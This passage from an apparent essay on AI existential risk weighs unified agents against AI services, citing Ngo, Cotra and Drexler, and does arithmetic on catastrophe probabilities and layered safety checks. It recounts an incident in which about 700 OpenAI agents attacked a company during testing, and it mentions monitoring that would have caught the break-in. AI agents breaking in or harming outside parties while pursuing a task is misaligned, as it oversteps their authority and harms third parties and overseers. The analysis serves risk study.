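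The commenter's reading fits the agents' motives better, but it isn't very reassuring. If trying very hard at a technical exercise can lead 700 agents to attack a company, a catastrophe might not require an agent with an open-ended goal. Cotra's "halfway" is a judgement about the direction of change, and there is no scale for measuring it. The harm was also easier to prevent than her comparison might suggest, since OpenAI had not applied its usual safeguards to these tests and says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

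OpenAI trained its models to be persistent and to work in teams because these abilities are useful and customers pay for them. The unwanted behaviour in the incident appears to have been a by-product of that demand. The 0.3 chance of agents without an incentive therefore depends partly on the market. Even if nobody wanted an agent with open-ended goals, strong demand for bounded agents could keep that chance high.

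### Are services safer?

Ngo thinks that superintelligent services would be significantly less likely than unified agents to cause an existential catastrophe, and he guesses that Drexler would agree. In *Comments on CAIS*, he still advises technical researchers to concentrate on agents with unbounded goals. He expects that people will eventually be able to build such agents, and that the agents will overtake the services because they would be organised more efficiently and work harder at improving themselves. He doesn't trust global coordination to stop anyone from building them.

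He also argues that a large risk offers more room for improvement. Cutting a 50% risk from agents by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk from services by nine-tenths removes only four and a half. This comparison depends on the 50% figure. If the risk from agents were 20%, cutting it by a tenth would remove two points, and the work on services would be more than twice as valuable. Ngo says he is less confident in this advice than in his other claims, and he makes an exception if research on services is significantly more tractable.

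AI services could also fail without a unified agent. Cottier and Shah describe a "creeping failure", in which people have time to notice the problems AI causes but carry on because the profit from each new use outweighs the problems it creates. Society comes to rely on a complicated system that may drift away from what people value or suddenly collapse.

Suppose the drug company has three independent checks on its services, each of which catches 90% of serious errors, so one error in 1,000 gets past all three. If the company drops one check to save money, one in 100 gets through, and it may hardly notice the difference. Dropping the second lets through one in ten, and dropping the third lets through all of them. The first cut therefore gives the company very little warning about the effect of the last.

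Services that run on one model can also fail together, because they share its weaknesses. The go-ahead that overcame an agent's doubts in July is a small example. Drexler's account already allows for this kind of danger. In Ngo's summary, a main job for safety researchers is to find out which combinations of services, tasks and selection pressures lead to risky behaviour. That research would have been useful at OpenAI, where each agent had a narrow assignment and the trouble came largely from their combination.

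Because services also carry some risk, a weaker incentive to build agents reduces the total risk by less than it reduces the chance of agents. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if unitary agents appear and 3% if the world has only services. When the probability of agents falls from 0.78 to 0.54, as above, the total risk falls from about 8.5% to about 6.8%. Halving the probability of an incentive therefore cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a fifth. If services were as dangerous as agents, it would not cut the risk at all.
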